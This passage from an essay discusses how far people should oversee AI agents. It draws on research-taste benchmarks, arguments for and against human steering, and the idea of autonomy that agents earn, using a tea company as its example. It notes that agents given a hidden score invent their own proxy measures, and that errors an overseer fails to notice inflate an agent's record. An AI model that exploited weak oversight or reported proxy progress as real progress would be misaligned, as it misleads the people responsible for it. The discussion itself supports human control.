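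The work people kept for themselves was mostly harder to test. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. This doesn't show that agents would plan badly, since researchers may also keep this work because they enjoy it or would have to answer for it.

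In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of that judgment, the choice of experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. In each run, a "Researcher" decided which experiments to try and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments, so a Researcher couldn't win just by being a better programmer. Each run had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

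Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared models with the best human attempt at each. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model got a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's overall multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

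This is strong evidence that choosing experiments need not remain a human job. But people supplied the problem, the data and the scoring function, so the model always had a measure of progress. To test how much that mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn took four of the problems, withheld the scoring function and the data used to measure progress, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5.

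With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its guess about the hidden score, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. An agent without a measure of success invents one, and a person who never asks what it is will see steady progress on it, whether or not it matches the real goal.

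The models had other weaknesses that a supervisor could correct. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions by models and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature, though none of the experts' submissions had one either. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

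Two other benchmarks come closer to that question, and models do less well on them. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals. It estimates that another researcher would agree with their 92 judgments 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

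Both benchmarks treat human choices as the standard, which is a limitation because a proposal that nobody published in 2026 may be better than those that people did publish. But the lack of an independent standard is part of the finding. A computer can confirm a model's surprising result in mathematics, but people have no comparable way to check a choice of what to work on, so they can't easily tell an agent's unusual insight from its bad judgment.

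### The case for less steering

Someone who wants people to step back can argue as follows:

1. Agents are getting better at inferring what people want.
2. People are bad at reviewing agents' work.
3. Automated checks review it better.
4. Human steering therefore adds cost and delay, and prevents few mistakes.

The first premise has a lot in its favour. In the example with 20 open choices, if an agent guesses each one correctly 99.5% of the time, the person doesn't need to specify any of them. But better inference helps only when the agent has something to infer from. Agents in the *SWE-Clar* experiment failed to discover many requirements even though they could ask a client. The owner could help by giving the agent access to her email, where it would find the complaints about the missed deliveries. She would then write less but expose more of her information, which is not always a smaller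 burden.

The experiments are discouraging on the second premise, particularly for prompts about single commands. But the result depends on what people review: they push back more on plans than on single commands, and they blocked more than half of an assistant's unrequested actions when the prompts used plain words. Poor reviewing may therefore be a reason to ask people different questions. A poor reviewer can also be indispensable. The owner may notice only one problem in four, but if a problem concerns why she wanted a second supplier, nobody else may notice it.

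Anthropic's automated check, which caught far more dangerous commands than people did, supports the third premise. So does a Harvard study of feedback on academic drafts. GPT-5.5 judged Claude's feedback better than paid experts' reports across 132 decided comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). One objection is that GPT-5.5, as an AI model, may be biased towards the way other models write. Former journal editors also favoured the AI feedback, which weakens this objection, although the people who wrote the drafts rated most human reports highly too.

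A deeper problem is that every check needs a standard. What counts as dangerous is much the same for everyone, so one automated check for danger can serve millions of people. But a check on the tea company's supplier can apply only the part of the owner's standard that she has written down.

The premises also don't support the whole conclusion. All three are about how well people and machines guess or review. If they are true, the owner should check less often and leave more of the checking to software, but it doesn't follow that she should also let the agents decide what the company needs.

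### The case for keeping it

The opposing argument starts from the claim that it is up to the person to decide what they want. An agent can be right about suppliers, but it can't be right in the same way about how much risk a company's owner should accept, because the company is hers. She may still decide badly. She might choose the cheapest firm out of impatience and regret it by December. An agent that knew her well could predict the regret, which would give it a reason to warn her but no more authority to choose for her than a perceptive employee would have.

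A better objection is that people can own a decision without making it. The owner could hire a purchasing manager and tell him to use his judgment, and an agent could have the same role. She would still be in charge as long as she could take the role back. But she will only do that if she learns of a reason to, so she still has to check some of the agent's work. The objection also leaves out other people. If her choice put her present supplier's employees out of work, they might reasonably think it wasn't only hers to make.

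The next premise is that what people want changes as results arrive. The junior researchers whom Wen and colleagues studied often discovered what they had meant to ask only after they had read an answer. But many wants hardly change. A company that pays its staff on the last day of the month doesn't need to rethink that each time. The premise therefore supports checking more often while the owner is still exploring and less often once she has settled on something, rather than using a fixed schedule for all work.

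The premise that *errors in aims pass every technical check* has the clearest examples. The trader's boxes were food-safe, cheap and plentiful. A proof checker would also accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody cares about. One could reply that agents can criticise aims too. An agent might ask the owner whether renting storage would protect her better, and many current models would probably raise this if she asked for objections to her plan. The benchmarks on research proposals suggest that models' judgment of what is worth doing still differs from experts', but that could change within a year or two. Even an excellent critic would need to know the purpose to tell that the aim had missed it.

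Finally, *someone must answer for the outcome*. This is true, and it is a reason for a business owner to keep the decisions she would have to explain, such as ending a contract, and to have enough information to explain them. But it doesn't require her to approve every action. She answers for a delivery driver's accident even though she wasn't in the van. Making an employee approve hundreds of actions that nobody could follow doesn't give a company more control, only someone to blame when an action goes wrong.

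The arguments for less and more steering can both be largely right. The first is about how often and how closely people check the execution, and the second is about which decisions they keep for themselves. The two conflict when a technical step involves a choice about the aim of the work, as can happen when a scientist asks an agent to "clean the data". If the agent reliably reports the choices within such a step, the scientist can make the important ones and stop watching the rest. Otherwise, she has to watch the work to find out what those choices are.

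### Autonomy that agents earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report accepts that people can't approve every action in a long run, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", with people relaxing the approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

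The approach allows several arrangements between approving everything and approving nothing. A person might approve certain actions beforehand, watch others as they happen, review a batch at the end of the day or let another AI system do the first review. Singapore's framework for agents proposes asking for approval when the stakes are high, when an action is irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually or when the user has set a boundary. Whatever the arrangement, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's work through controls that the agent can't tamper with.

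For the tea company, it might look like this.

| Decision | Can the owner undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How to lay out the price table | Yes, in minutes | The agent |
| Whether to drop a firm from the ranking | Yes, if she hears about it | The agent, which reports the choice |
| Whether to write to a manufacturer | No | The owner, who reads the letter |
| Whether to sign a two-year contract | Only at a high price | The owner |

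Reversibility is a useful guide because the owner can often judge it without knowing how the agent works. An action's reversibility can also change. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo each group at once, which would move some decisions up the table. But some harm is slow and looks reversible at every step. The owner could cancel any one month's order with Firm C, but after two years of such orders her old supplier might no longer want her business.

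Autonomy is hard to earn because an agent's record is evidence only about similar work. OpenAI's results in checking training runs and in inference coding differed so much that an engineer who had seen only the first would badly misjudge the second. If the tea company's agent has reordered boxes correctly 100 times, that record gives the owner good reason to let it reorder without her approval, but very little reason to let it negotiate a contract.

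Even on similar work, a clean record can be weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that fails badly once in 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 100 without a bad failure. A record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 4% of tasks and its owner notices a quarter of those cases. She will see a failure in only 1% of tasks. Over 100 tasks, she has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures, although about four have probably occurred. An inattentive owner will therefore grant autonomy sooner than a careful one, on worse evidence, and will then check even less.

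The owner's agent may switch to a better model overnight, but its track record comes from the old one. The new model will probably do most of the same work at least as well, but it may also attempt things the old one would not have. Building a new record from nothing after every update would be too expensive for a small company. The owner could instead keep a few old jobs whose right answers she knows, including the search that once ended with the trader, and test the new model on them before letting it reorder boxes unsupervised.
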